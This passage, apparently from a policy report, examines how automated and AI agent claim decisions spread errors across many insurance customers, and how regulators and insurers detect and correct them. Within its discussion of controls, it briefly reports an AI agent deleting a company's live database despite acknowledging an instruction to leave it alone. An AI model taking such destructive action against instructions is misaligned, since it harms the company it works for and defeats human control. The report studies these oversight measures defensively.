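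Selection can also work in the opposite direction, because the patients whom an insurer wrongs most seriously may be too ill to appeal or may have no relative to do it for them. A reversal does not always mean the first decision was careless, since an appeal can bring in medical records the first reviewer never received.

The complaint's two figures describe different groups of people. Its source for the 0.2 per cent appeal rate is a study of 2021 claims in the Affordable Care Act's insurance marketplaces, not Medicare Advantage. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, UnitedHealth Group denies the alleged error rate and notes that the 90 per cent figure appears to cover Medicare Advantage plans across the whole market.

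Potter gives figures for Medicare Advantage as a whole. In 2023 insurers refused 3.2 million requests to approve care in advance. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12 per cent of the refusals, and more than 80 per cent of those appeals succeeded. Under the same assumptions, and with a reversal rate of 80 per cent, between 9.6 and 97.6 per cent of all the refusals were wrong. That means at least 300,000 wrong refusals, though the figures do not show how many involved an algorithm.

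An insurer could quickly narrow the range of possible error rates for nH Predict by having independent doctors reassess 100 randomly chosen denials, whether or not the patients had appealed. The doctors could estimate the error rate to within about 10 percentage points, which would be enough to show whether it was closer to 10 or 90 per cent.

### How few denials lead to an appeal

The best public data on appeals come from the marketplaces, where federal law makes insurers report them. In 2024 insurers on HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace, received 451 million claims from in-network providers and denied about 85 million, according to *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) by KFF, a US health policy research organisation. Customers appealed at least 262,982 of these denials, or about 0.3 per cent.

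KFF calculates that insurers upheld their decision in 66 per cent of appeals, although its published counts imply that 37 per cent of appeals succeeded, rather than 34. Either way, appeals overturned only about one denial in 900. Customers who lost could sometimes ask for an independent review, but only about 4 per cent of them did.

These data understate how often people get a denial corrected, because a doctor's office may fix a wrong code and resubmit the claim, which does not count as an appeal. Many denials are for routine administrative problems, such as duplicate claims and missing information, which made up 25 per cent of the reasons insurers gave. Lack of medical necessity made up only 5 per cent. KFF cannot match appeals to the reasons for denial, so the appeal rate for disputed medical judgements may be much higher than 0.3 per cent.

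The gap between 0.3 per cent on the marketplaces and 12 per cent in Medicare Advantage probably reflects what people have at stake. The marketplace figures cover bills for treatment already given, while the Medicare figures cover care that patients are still waiting for and their doctors want to provide.

That difference determines whether appeals can serve as a warning. In the burst-pipe example, suppose again that all the extra errors are denials, so total denials rise from 300 to 359 a day and burst-pipe denials rise from 20 to 79. The table shows how many appeals would eventually follow from 30 days of denials at each appeal rate.

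| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| All claims, 0.3% appeal | 28 | 33 |
| Burst-pipe claims, 0.3% appeal | 2 | 7 |
| All claims, 12% appeal | 1,080 | 1,292 |
| Burst-pipe claims, 12% appeal | 72 | 284 |

At the marketplace rate, the company-wide total would rise by only five appeals, which is within normal variation. Someone who counted appeals by claim type would see a suspicious rise in burst-pipe appeals, from two to seven. At the Medicare Advantage rate, the fault would be obvious in both the company-wide total and the burst-pipe count. Appeal rates for home insurance could differ from both rates. Any warning would come late, because customers take time to appeal.

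A small number of appeals is poor evidence that decisions are right. A high success rate is a better reason to act, even when there are few appeals. If five of seven burst-pipe appeals succeed, the insurer should correct those five and also check a random sample of the burst-pipe denials that nobody appealed.

### Michigan checks the cases that nobody appealed

Michigan's unemployment insurance agency eventually carried out such a check, after one of the worst known failures of automated decisions in public insurance. In October 2013, the agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to detect fraudulent benefit claims. Until August 2015, the system could issue both accusations and findings of fraud without any employee reading the file.

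Claimants' lawsuits describe how this worked. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the software sometimes spread them evenly over every week of the quarter. A worker who earned $6,000 in January and then lost the job could appear to have earned about $460 a week until the end of March, including the weeks when they claimed benefits. The system then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer used. If the person didn't answer within ten days, the system could record fraud. The state demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

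In 2017 the agency published the results of its review. MiDAS had decided 40,195 cases without human involvement, and 85 per cent of its fraud findings were wrong. In another 22,589 cases with some human involvement, 44 per cent were wrong. Together, that makes about 44,000 wrong findings in roughly 22 months. Unlike the figure for nH Predict, these are real error rates, because the agency did not review only the cases that people had appealed.

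The lower error rate in the second group suggests that human involvement helped, but those cases may have been different from the start. An error rate of 44 per cent is still far too high for accusations of fraud, and it is consistent with automation bias.

The people affected and their lawyers exposed the problem, through appeals and a federal lawsuit in April 2015. By then the system had been running for 18 months. The state refunded about $21 million and in 2022 agreed to pay another $20 million in a settlement. Some claimants had gone bankrupt in the meantime.

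### The 2023 Medicaid renewal error

An error in Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes, affected about ten times as many people and ended much sooner. States must try to renew each person's coverage automatically from data they already hold. Some states' software checked eligibility for the whole household instead of for each person.

Children qualify at higher family incomes than adults, so a child could still be eligible even if a parent now earned too much. The state should have renewed that child's cover, but the software sent the family a form instead. If nobody returned it, the child lost cover too.

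During the pandemic, federal rules had stopped states from removing most people from Medicaid, so faulty settings could do little harm. States began removing people again in April 2023. On 30 August the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, wrote to every state about the error and told them to check their systems. Three weeks later it announced that 29 states and the District of Columbia had found the problem, and that nearly 500,000 people, many of them children, would get their coverage back. That averages more than 3,000 people a day over the five months from April through August.

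Because the error was uniform, once the federal agency had recognised the wrong rule, states could search for everyone they had applied it to and restore their cover as a group, without waiting for each family to appeal. However, a child who missed treatment in June gained little from a correction in September. The error also appeared in 30 separately run programmes, so a state that compared its results with its neighbours' might have found nothing unusual.

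### Is the lack of review an injury in itself?

In all these cases, people can disagree about how many decisions were wrong. Schwarcz argues that the number is not all that matters, because an insurer that denies a claim without meaningful human review injures the customer even if the denial is correct.

Schwarcz's argument concerns the US law of bad faith, which lets customers recover more than the unpaid claim when an insurer unreasonably refuses or delays payment. In most states, a customer must first show that the insurer's decision was wrong. Only a few allow a lawsuit based solely on how the insurer made the decision. Schwarcz wants courts to give that process much more weight and to treat heavily automated denials as strong evidence of bad faith.

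He describes three harms. The customer suffers an indignity because no person considered the loss before the insurer rejected the claim. The customer also has no real voice, since uploading documents for an algorithm is different from explaining the circumstances to someone who can respond. And the insurer damages a relationship in which it had promised help when the customer needed it. Secrecy makes all three worse because customers may not know whether a person read their claim.

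The Philadelphia case, which involved a cancelled policy rather than a denied claim, shows why an outcome test can be too narrow. The woman's documents may have been inadequate under GEICO's rules, but she was harmed because she didn't know that and so had no chance to send better ones.

A test of the process would also suit common-cause errors, because whether doctors had time to read the files is the same question for all 300,000 patients, while the need for treatment must be judged separately for each. Schwarcz expects such a test to make class actions easier, and he accepts that the cost could raise premiums.

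The main objection to human review is that it could make decisions worse. Schwarcz acknowledges that people working with an AI system often do less well than the system alone, because they reject some of its correct answers. A customer might then be treated more respectfully but get a less accurate decision. He replies that fair treatment and public trust may justify some loss of accuracy and some extra cost.

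The objection's strength depends on the AI's accuracy. In the InsClaimBench tests, claims experts were much more accurate than any of the models at deciding whether to pay, so review by a careful expert would probably improve on those models' decisions. The objection would be stronger if newer models became more accurate than the experts. The research that Schwarcz cites on fair process comes largely from courts, policing and workplaces. It makes his account of the harm plausible, but it does not measure how insurance customers feel about a quick, correct and well-explained denial from a machine.

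Schwarcz suggests that insurers could use AI to speed up full payments and leave denials and reductions to people. He notes that the insurer Lemonade reported fully automating about 55 per cent of its claim approvals by the end of 2025. Leaving denials and reductions to people would protect customers from automated refusals but not from every automated mistake. If an agent applied a $1,000 deductible instead of $500, it would record an approval even though the customer was underpaid by $500.

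His proposal would also leave out many of the people most exposed to automated denials. Federal law prevents the more than 150 million Americans with employer health coverage from bringing these state bad faith claims. They can recover the benefits an insurer owed them, but not damages for how it handled the claim.

Courts would also have to decide what counts as meaningful review. A 2023 federal rule requires a suitable professional to review medical denials in Medicare Advantage, but it does not define the review, and Schwarcz thinks that even 1.2 seconds might technically satisfy it. A minimum time could lead reviewers to focus on the time spent instead of the claim. If reviewers rarely overrule the software, it could be accurate, or they could have stopped checking it carefully. Testing them with planted errors would help show which is true.

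## What supervisors' data and examinations show

Michigan learned how often its fraud software was wrong by reviewing tens of thousands of cases, including those nobody had appealed. Supervisors of private insurers seldom have that kind of evidence and depend mostly on what companies report. Australia has one of the fullest public collections of this data. Licensed financial firms there must tell ASIC, the regulator that investigated the missing discounts, about significant breaches of their obligations. The reports come from banks, lenders and advisers as well as insurers, and the published figures do not separate AI systems from older software. US regulators have drafted questions specifically about AI, but they keep the answers confidential.

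### How long firms take to notice

ASIC's *Reportable situations data dashboard* (2026) counts 11,838 reports in the year to June 2026, down from 12,001 the year before. These totals are a poor guide to how often things go wrong. One report can cover a single customer or thousands, and ASIC notes that a firm may report a lot because it is good at finding its own errors.

ASIC's *Insights from the reportable situations regime* (2024) covers 12,298 reports from July 2023 to June 2024. The median time from the first instance of a breach to the start of an investigation was 73 days. The mean was 415 days, because some breaches went unnoticed for many years, and in 23 per cent of cases the time was more than a year. This interval measures nearly the same thing as the detection delay in the burst-pipe example, but it also includes any wait between noticing a problem and starting to investigate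 it.

Breaches that affected more customers had usually run for longer:

| Customers affected | Median days until investigation began | Mean days until investigation began | Median days to investigate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 225 | 17 |
| 2–9 | 90.5 | 362 | 23 |
| 10–99 | 177 | 706 | 39 |
| 100–999 | 328 | 1,018 | 104 |
| 1,000–99,999 | 470 | 1,241 | 121 |
| 100,000 or more | 873 | 1,967 | 120 |

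ASIC takes this pattern as a reason for firms to find breaches faster. Delay adds customers, but it cannot explain most of the difference between the rows. The median delay in the bottom row is about 18 times that in the top row, while the number of customers is at least 100,000 times as large. At a steady daily rate, the longer delay would affect only 18 times as many customers. The rest of the difference must come from how many customers the error reaches each day, which is why a shared cause is so dangerous.

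The table also can't be used to predict how long a new error will last, because only errors that escape early detection reach the lower rows. The burst-pipe fault makes 59 extra wrong decisions a day, so if the insurer stopped it within 16 days, it would affect fewer than 1,000 customers and fall into a higher row. Even so, the example's assumption of 90 days does not look pessimistic compared with a median of 470 days for breaches that affected between 1,000 and 99,999 customers.

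General insurance, which includes home and motor policies, accounted for 25 per cent of the reports, with 1,935 reports about motor insurance alone. The detection times above combine all sectors. The closest figure for insurers is the median of 52 days for the pricing failures that ASIC examined separately.

There is no clear sign that firms are getting faster at finding breaches. In the first release of these data, by ASIC (2022), 18 per cent of reports concerned breaches that took more than a year to find. The share was 17 per cent the following year, according to Mondaq's *ASIC's latest report reveals lingering concerns in reportable situations regime*. It later rose to 23 per cent, but ASIC attributes much of that rise to a rule change in October 2023, after which firms no longer had to report many breaches that affected one customer. Those breaches are usually the quickest to find. After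 allowing for the change, ASIC found detection times broadly similar to the year before.

### Who notices

Employees and business units found 48 per cent of the breaches reported in 2023–24. Compliance departments found another 16 per cent and customers' complaints to the firm 15 per cent. Internal audit found only 3 per cent and ASIC 0.6 per cent. Complaints to the firm or to an outside dispute service revealed a larger share, 28 per cent, of the breaches in which customers had lost money.

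The 48 per cent figure matters to insurers that replace staff with AI agents. A claims handler who sees an odd denial can tell a supervisor, and an insurer loses those warnings if nobody handles the claims. But the figure probably overstates how well employees catch software errors. Firms named staff negligence or error as a cause in 60 per cent of reports and a system deficiency in only 7 per cent, so employees were often reporting human mistakes, which an agent might not make.

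The causes firms give may also be wrong. ASIC found that many firms blamed staff alone even after similar breaches, and it told them to look for underlying faults in systems or procedures.

### Where the time goes

ASIC also examined why some firms report so little. It chose 14 firms of different sizes and sectors that had lodged few reports or none, then read their procedures and three months of their incident registers. ASIC's *Reportable situations* found that 31 per cent of the breaches these firms did report had taken more than a year to identify. On average, they reported a breach 534 days after it first occurred and finished compensating customers after 632 days. An investigation took an average of 39 days once it had started.

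Most of the delay therefore came before anyone started to investigate. Half of the firms had recorded fewer than five incidents in three months, which ASIC considered very low even after allowing for differences in the firms' sectors and business models. Some counted an event as an incident only if the loss exceeded a high minimum. The firm with the simplest definition, an event where "something has gone wrong", recorded comparatively many incidents. High thresholds are a particular problem for common-cause errors, because each customer's loss can be small while the total is large.

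One case closely resembles the burst-pipe example. A customer complained that an annual statement contained wrong information. Staff gave the customer another way to produce a correct statement and took the matter no further. The head of compliance learned of the problem more than two months after the first complaint, by which time eight more had arrived. The error affected about 16 per cent of the firm's customers.

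At another firm, the written procedure itself allowed 42 days to begin investigating an incident: 14 for front-line staff to record it, 21 for a second group to decide whether it raised a compliance question, and seven for the compliance team to start investigating. If an insurer followed this timetable while its agent kept misreading the burst-pipe exclusion, the agent could make almost 2,500 more wrong decisions after an employee first noticed the problem.

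But this firm took an average of 487 days from the first instance of a breach to the start of an investigation. Even if it had used all 42 days every time, the procedure would account for less than a tenth of the delay. Shorter escalation deadlines would help, but the firm mainly needed to notice its errors sooner.

ASIC picked these firms because they reported so few breaches, and they are probably worse than average at finding them. The review is therefore better evidence of how detection fails than of how often it fails.

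### What self-reports leave out

Firms can report only the errors they find. In 2025–26, only 18 per cent of firms with an Australian financial services licence lodged a report, although they earned about 80 per cent of all licensees' revenue. The rest may have had no errors to report or may not have looked for them. ASIC does not verify the reports. It also does not publish the number of correct decisions, so readers cannot calculate an error rate from its data.

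Early totals also tend to be too low. Firms first estimated that the breaches they reported in 2022–23 had cost customers A$448 million. After another year of investigation, the estimate had risen by 40 per cent, to more than A$629 million. ASIC left 136 reports out of its 2024–25 dashboard because readers could have viewed them individually. These were about 1 per cent of that year's reports, but the breaches they described affected 5.4 million customers.

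Small errors have also become less visible to supervisors. Since June 2025, firms have not had to report some kinds of breach, including misleading statements, if the breach affected no more than ten people, cost them no more than A$1,000 in total, and was fixed by the firm within 60 days. The exemption spares firms paperwork over isolated mistakes, but it could also hide a pattern. If an AI agent misstates the deductible to many customers and staff correct each A$500 loss as a separate incident, each incident might qualify.

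Australian general insurers also report breaches of their industry's code of practice to the General Insurance Code Governance Committee. They recorded 70,325 breaches in 2024–25, of which 59 per cent concerned claims, according to Libatique's *Code breaches surge as insurers fumbled claims timelines*. The committee's *Claims delays and communication gaps continue to affect insurance customers* (2026) links many of these to late updates and decisions.

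The total was 20.5 per cent higher than the year before, but most of the increase comes from one insurer's correction to the previous year's figure. *Breach breakdown*, a trade-press summary, reports that this figure fell from 67,394 to 58,385 after the insurer said it had reported over 9,000 breaches too many. Against the original figure, the increase would have been about 4 per cent.

More than half of the insurers that missed important claims deadlines could not say how many days late they had been. *'Don't just blame your staff for code breaches'* reports that the committee criticised insurers for gaps in how they use data to find patterns. Working out how late a decision was takes only two dates. An insurer without them is unlikely to be ready to monitor an AI agent, because finding a misread exclusion takes far more information.

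### What US examiners ask about AI

Twelve US states have tested the NAIC's draft questionnaire, the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, on insurers since March 2026. Some added it to examinations already planned, while others sent it as a separate inquiry, and each state could change the questions. The states met nearly weekly to compare experiences, and a central survey collected the insurers' views.

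The pilot tested the questionnaire rather than the insurers. It produced no public error rates, and the states asked different things in different settings, so the answers they collected would be hard to combine. Hilton reports in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* that regulators expected only ten companies to take part when they announced the plan.

Version 5.0, from September 2026, has four parts. In the first part, insurers count their AI systems and list their models. In the other three, they describe how they govern this AI, answer detailed questions about high-risk models, and list the data those models use. Examiners can stop after the first part if an insurer uses little AI or uses it only where the risk is low.

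The second part contains the questions most relevant to mass errors. For systems that directly affect consumers, the NAIC asks whether a human is in the loop, whether the system handles a high volume of transactions, how the company finds and resolves errors, and whether it cut staff when it introduced the system. It also asks how the company assesses a system's autonomy and reversibility. It makes sense to ask these questions together, because an undetected error could reach the most customers at an insurer that reports high volume, staff cuts and no clear way of finding errors.

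This part comes in two versions, a narrative and a checklist, which contain different questions. Those about volume, error handling, staff cuts and reversibility appear only in the narrative. The checklist has a question missing from the narrative, about whether the company identifies, tracks and addresses complaints that result from AI systems. A state that used one version unchanged would therefore miss questions in the other.

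The question about complaints is also hard to answer, because a customer who disputes a burst-pipe denial usually won't know that an AI agent made the decision. The insurer can count the complaint as AI-related only by matching it to a log that shows which system handled the claim.

For each high-risk model, the questionnaire asks for the version number, the date of the last test, and how the company monitors accuracy, model drift and declining performance. An examiner who saw that the last test predated the current version would have good reason to ask more. The draft defines drift as a decline caused by changes in data or conditions since training. The burst-pipe fault would not count as drift, because the vendor changed the model while the claims stayed the same. An insurer could therefore truthfully report no drift while its agent wrongly denied 59 extra claims a day. The broader question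 about performance should still reveal the problem if the insurer measures accuracy.

Insurers decide for themselves which models are high-risk, and the draft instructs them to consider materiality, defined as an amount large enough to influence an examiner's view of the insurer's finances. If the agent had underpaid 5,310 customers by $500 each, the total would be about $2.7 million. That is roughly 0.1 per cent of the invented insurer's annual claim payments, assuming 1,700 claims a day at an average of $3,500, and would hardly affect its solvency. However, the questionnaire counts models with a direct consumer impact separately from those with a material financial impact, so examiners are less likely to overlook such a system.

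The draft includes no questions about how many customers the company's past errors affected or how long those errors lasted. Examiners may add such questions, and the answers would be more informative than a description of the procedure for finding errors.

### Insurers' objections and what changed

Trade groups criticised the project heavily before the pilot began. In *AI Systems Evaluation Tool 2.0* (2025), the American Council of Life Insurers accepted that regulators need to understand how companies use AI, but asked for a "targeted, streamlined, outcome-focused" tool that avoided needless complexity and protected confidential information.

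Regulators addressed many of these points in draft version 5.0 of the NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*, according to a staff summary of the changes. The draft stresses that the questionnaire only supplements the existing examination handbooks, which still determine which companies examiners question. Companies can provide an inventory they already keep, and examiners can accept answers a company gave another state if they are still current. Examiners can also ask less about generalized linear models, a long-established statistical method common in insurance pricing.

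Other revisions expand the information requested from companies. Staff explicitly asked for a list of each company's models, which the earlier draft had only implied. They also added questions about how companies explain AI decisions and oversee models from vendors. They removed the definition of "degree of potential harm to consumers" and added one for direct consumer impact. The new term is easier to apply because it depends on what a system does, but it does not distinguish a system that could harm ten people from one that could harm 10,000.

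The demand for a focus on outcomes has merit, since an insurer can have a polished governance document and still have a high error rate. But meeting it would require insurers to give examiners audit results, reversed decisions and numbers of affected customers, which are more sensitive than a description of their governance committees.

Keeping companies' answers confidential involves a similar trade-off. Companies may be franker if competitors and claimants' lawyers can't read their answers, but other insurers then can't learn from an error they may share. Companies may be guarded even when their answers are confidential. A law-firm article, Mondaq's *What to do if you receive a NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool*, advises insurers to treat a pilot request as an early examination that could influence what regulators look at next.

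PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* reports that the NAIC planned to take public comment on version 5.0 for 30 days and on version 6.0 for 14 days, then vote on version 7.0 at the autumn meeting. It is unclear whether regulators adopted that version there.

### "A human is in the loop"

In a talk to US regulators in August 2026, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best gave the fullest public account of what insurers tell outsiders about their controls. He said the talk did not change how AM Best rates companies. His evidence comes mainly from conversations with insurers, because the agency has no formal process for collecting data on AI governance.

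According to NAIC minutes, the answer Imsirovic hears most consistently from insurers is that a human is in the loop. When Iowa's commissioner asked whether written procedures were beginning to appear, he replied that most of what he hears comes in conversation and that he has not seen much documentation. This assurance therefore rests largely on companies' word, although they may have documents that they do not show to a rating agency.

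Even if every company could document that it keeps a person in the loop, that would mean little, since doctors were also in the loop for Cigna's batch denials. Imsirovic suggested asking whether the reviewer has enough information, time and authority to question the result. He also said a company should be able to show a case in which a person challenged a result, changed it or stopped the process, but one case proves only that intervention is possible. The share of wrong recommendations that reviewers catch would be much better evidence, and an insurer can measure it by planting errors.

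Imsirovic applied the same reasoning to monitoring. If a model's performance slipped, the company should have changed a threshold, restricted the model's use or added human review. He called a dashboard that never leads to action weak evidence of control. This test is useful, but a dashboard may also have led to no action because nothing went wrong. An examiner could check by asking whether any measure on the dashboard had ever crossed its alarm limit, and what the company did next.

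In his view, agents need more concrete evidence because a single mistake can cause others and pass through several steps before anyone has time to stop it. He listed tested permissions, logs the company can use to reconstruct what the agent did, a switch that returns the process to a safe state, and a person with the authority to override it. The amount of control should depend on what the agent does, since looking up a policy is much less dangerous than changing cover or issuing a payment.

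He also warned that a company can approve a model and still not know how risky the finished system is. The prompt, stored notes, tools and permissions all affect what an agent does. In tests of simulated cyberattacks by the UK's AI Security Institute, models performed 59 per cent better when researchers gave them ten times the computing budget, with no retraining. The NAIC questionnaire asks for a model's version number, which would stay the same if an insurer rewrote the prompt or let the agent issue payments.

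Imsirovic expects the gradual spread of AI tools within companies to cause more trouble than deliberate risk-taking. A pilot succeeds, more employees start using the tool, and the company realises only later that its procedures and lines of responsibility have not kept up. He was most concerned about companies new to AI; those that started earlier tend to have higher ratings and better-established risk management. This is one analyst's impression, and companies with good controls are presumably also the most willing to describe them.

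### Which duties bind insurers

Most of the detailed expectations about AI monitoring are guidance, while the binding duties are mostly older and more general.

In the United States, insurers must obey state laws on unfair trade practices and unfair claims settlement whether a person or an AI agent makes the decision. The NAIC's Model Bulletin on AI, from December 2023, mainly explains how existing law applies, but it also sets out what else regulators expect, including a written programme for governing AI systems. It takes effect in a state when that state's regulator issues it. Examiners can send insurers a questionnaire that includes questions about such programmes. The questionnaire states that these questions create no new requirements, but an insurer can't simply decline to answer when examiners send it under their legal powers.

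Neither document ensures that supervisors learn of an error promptly. Examiners choose when to ask their questions, which may be years after an error began, and the questionnaire does not require insurers to notify them when they discover one. California has added a binding rule that requires insurers to assess AI among the long-term risks to their finances, according to Insurance Journal's *California Finalizes Long-Term Solvency Requirements for Insurers* (2026), but an error that costs thousands of customers $500 each would probably be too small to matter in that assessment.

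Australia's reporting duty is stricter, and it covers AI agents although they are not named in it. A firm that fails to report a significant breach can face civil and criminal penalties. It usually has 30 days to report, counted from when it knows there are reasonable grounds to believe a reportable breach has occurred, or is reckless about whether there are. An undetected error can therefore continue for years without the firm missing the deadline. Separate licence conditions require adequate compliance and risk management systems, so a firm that does not look for errors may still break the law.

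The EU's AI Act is binding law, but its high-risk category for insurance covers only systems that assess risk or set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. An agent that handles burst-pipe claims or changes motor policies falls outside it. Suppliers of high-risk systems must monitor them after release and report serious incidents, and insurers that use them must monitor their operation and assign competent people to oversee them. The Act originally applied these duties from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 at the latest, so the start date may now be later.

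In August 2025, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) published an opinion explaining to national supervisors how existing insurance law applies to AI systems outside the AI Act's high-risk category, including rules on record-keeping and human oversight. Imsirovic described EIOPA's approach, like the NAIC's, as proportionate to risk. The opinion does not bind insurers, but supervisors can enforce the laws it interprets. A European home insurer therefore has general duties to manage its risks and treat customers fairly, but it would not have to report serious incidents involving its claims agent under the AI Act, because that duty applies to high-risk systems.

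## Designing monitoring, escalation and reversal

Insurance law generally requires companies to control their systems but lets them choose how. Singapore has published some of the most detailed advice on method. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), collects practices and case studies from many industries. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the financial regulator, issued broader guidelines on AI risk in October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and start to take effect in October 2027, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). The controls over an AI system's life cycle start in October 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert. MAS also plans to consult in 2027 on further guidance for agents, according to Tan's *MAS rolls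 out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026).

Nobody appears to have published a trial of a full set of controls at an insurer. The table lists the main controls, roughly in the order they would apply to an error, with the best support for each. "Calculation" means arithmetic on stated assumptions, mostly from the burst-pipe example.

| Control | Best available support |
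|---|---|
| Replay of past cases | Calculation |
| Running beside staff without acting | Calculation, expert advice |
| Staged release | Calculation, cases outside insurance |
| Retesting after every change | Cases outside insurance |
| Permissions by type of action | Expert advice |
| Hard checks against the policy record | Case outside insurance |
| Daily limits and circuit breakers | Calculation, expert advice |
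| Handing single cases to staff | Trial in online retail |
| Stratified audits and control charts | Calculation |
| Comparing the agent's statements with the record | Tests with simulated customers |
| Grouping complaints by cause | Cases, some in insurance |
| Escalating a suspected pattern | Calculation, cases at financial firms |
| Rollback | Small experiments on files and databases |
| Look-back review | Insurance cases |

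### Before release

In a replay, the insurer runs a new version of the agent on old claims whose right answers it already knows. If the insurer keeps 20 past claims for each of its 20 claim types, a replay covers 400 cases. The faulty update would get about 12 of the 20 burst-pipe claims wrong, so the insurer could reject it before it harmed anyone. A replay is more likely to miss a smaller fault. If the new version got 5 per cent of burst-pipe claims wrong, there would be a 36 per cent chance that it got all 20 replayed claims right.

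Before the insurer replays past cases to test the agent, experts should decide those cases again, because some of the original decisions were wrong. The insurer also has to hide the old decisions from the agent, which could otherwise copy them. Replays work least well for conversations, because an old transcript contains answers only to the questions the previous version of the agent asked.

The next step is to let the new version process today's claims and record what it would do, while staff or the old version make the real decisions. This can expose problems that old files don't contain, such as a weather feed that has started to use the wrong time zone. Reviewers need to look only at the disagreements, although they would then miss any mistake that both versions make. If the old and new versions made unrelated mistakes, each at the usual 1 per cent rate, they would disagree on about 40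 of 2,000 decisions a day. With the faulty update, they would disagree on almost 100, about 60 of them burst-pipe claims.

In a staged release, the new version decides a small share of real cases first. At 5 per cent, it would receive five burst-pipe claims a day and make about three extra wrong decisions instead of 59. The insurer should choose the cases at random, because starting with easy ones would protect customers at first but reveal little about the hard ones.

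IMDA's framework describes how GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, released AI coding assistants in stages. GovTech gave them to its own employees first, without outside connections and only for lower-risk systems, before expanding to other agencies. It fixed some network problems during the rollout, but the case study gives no count of errors avoided. According to NAIC minutes, Nevada regulator Gennady Stolyarov mentioned a contrasting case in August 2026, in which a July 2024 update by the security company CrowdStrike went out across its clients' systems and disabled airlines and other businesses.

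The first stage has to last long enough for reviewers to detect a fault. Suppose that each day they check one case of each claim type handled by the new version, and use the earlier control charts, which need at least four errors to raise an alarm. In two weeks they would catch the burst-pipe fault 99.6 per cent of the time. If the fault affected only 20 per cent of burst-pipe claims, they would catch it about 30 per cent of the time, so the audit has to continue after full release.

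An insurer can run a replay after every change, even a minor one, because a replay needs little human work once experts have settled the answers. IMDA's framework recommends reviewing changes to models, tools and business conditions, but suggests a lighter review for minor ones such as refined prompts. Making that review too light is risky, because in the Claude Code case an instruction to be less wordy contributed to worse code.

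Replay and staged release both depend on the vendor letting the insurer keep the old version while it tests the new one. If the vendor can replace the model without notice, the insurer can still replay the same 400 cases every night, but it would find the burst-pipe fault only the next morning, after about 59 extra wrong decisions.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026) proposes frequent retesting, for example every quarter, for companies that buy insurance against their own agents' mistakes. A quarterly schedule may suit an outside auditor, but a fault that began just after one test could run for 90 days before the next.

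### While the agent acts

The agent's permissions should depend on what it is about to do. Looking up a policy can be automatic, while a cancellation or a large payment may need a person's approval. IMDA's framework gives the example of requiring approval for payments above a preset amount. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a paper on IT operations, recommends tying each approval to the exact action shown to the reviewer and setting the approval to expire. Under that rule, approval to pay one claimant $3,500 could not authorise a second payment.

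Requiring approval for an AI agent's actions based on their reversibility can generate many requests. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) replayed 1,209 recorded runs of an AI agent doing harmless simulated tasks and found that such a rule would have triggered 1,904 permission requests, or about 1.6 per task. At that rate, an insurer with 2,000 cases a day would face about 3,150 requests a day. The runs all came from one older model, and an insurer's mix of tasks would differ.

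*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) advises companies to limit alert fatigue by setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. If the workload exceeds that maximum, the company should slow the agents, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

Fixed checks in the software around the agent reduce the need for approvals. The software can compare the deductible with the policy record before a claim payment, block a cancellation while a customer's payment or document is still unprocessed, and stop the agent from confirming that a car is covered until the car appears on the policy.

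An instruction in the prompt is a poor substitute for a limit enforced by software. *Bounded Loops* (2026) describes how an agent deleted a company's live database in July 2025 after acknowledging an instruction to leave it alone, which no software enforced. The paper also reports an unenforced limit in its own system, and suggests asking which test would fail if someone removed the enforcement. If none would, the company does not know that the check works.

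SAFR, an industry framework backed by MAS, applies similar checks to AI agents in finance. According to Fintech News Singapore, it covers authorising an agent's actions, referring some to a person and recording decisions before the action takes place. Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation.

### Limits on many actions at once

Approvals and fixed checks examine one action at a time, but *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) points out that individually safe actions can be dangerous together. For example, 79 burst-pipe denials in a day suggest a fault, even though a single denial is ordinary. A circuit breaker automatically pauses the agent when such a total crosses a preset limit.

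Suppose the insurer allows 40 burst-pipe denials a day, twice the usual number, before the breaker stops the agent. If all the extra errors are denials, the agent would reach the limit after about 51 claims, having wrongly denied about 30 extra claims. But on the day of a hard freeze, with 1,000 burst-pipe claims, correct denials alone would reach the limit after about 200 claims. The other 800 households would have to wait when they most needed the money.

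A limit on the share of denials works better. A breaker that trips when half of the last 50 burst-pipe claims are denied would stop the faulty agent after about 25 claims and 15 extra wrong denials. At the normal denial rate of 20 per cent, false alarms would occur less than once in ten years if claims were independent. But storms bring similar claims together, so false alarms would be more common in practice.

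No single limit suits every insurer. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), which covers networks and IT systems, describes such limits as mechanical points at which an agent must stop, hand over or roll back, but says the risk threshold has to be calibrated for each deployment. An insurer can calibrate its threshold by testing a proposed limit on several years of past claims, including those from the worst storms.

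*The CASE Framework* (2026) proposes an error budget, the number of mistakes a system may make before it loses some of its freedom to act:

error budget = (1 − target accuracy) × number of decisions

With a target of 99 per cent, the insurer's error budget is 600 errors in 30 days. The faulty agent would use it up in about eight days, or in half a day if burst-pipe claims had a separate budget of 30. The insurer has to estimate the number of errors from audits, so an error budget can't respond faster than the audits do. A breaker based on denials needs no audit, but it would miss any fault that left the number of denials unchanged.

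### What a pause costs

A pause delays good decisions as well as bad ones. If p is the chance that an alarm is real, stopping all burst-pipe decisions for a day prevents 59p wrong decisions on average and delays 100 customers. Let w be the harm from a wrong decision and d the harm from a day's wait. The pause is worthwhile when:

p > 100d / 59w

If a wrong denial is 20 times as bad as a day's wait, the insurer should pause even if there is only about an 8 per cent chance that the fault is real.

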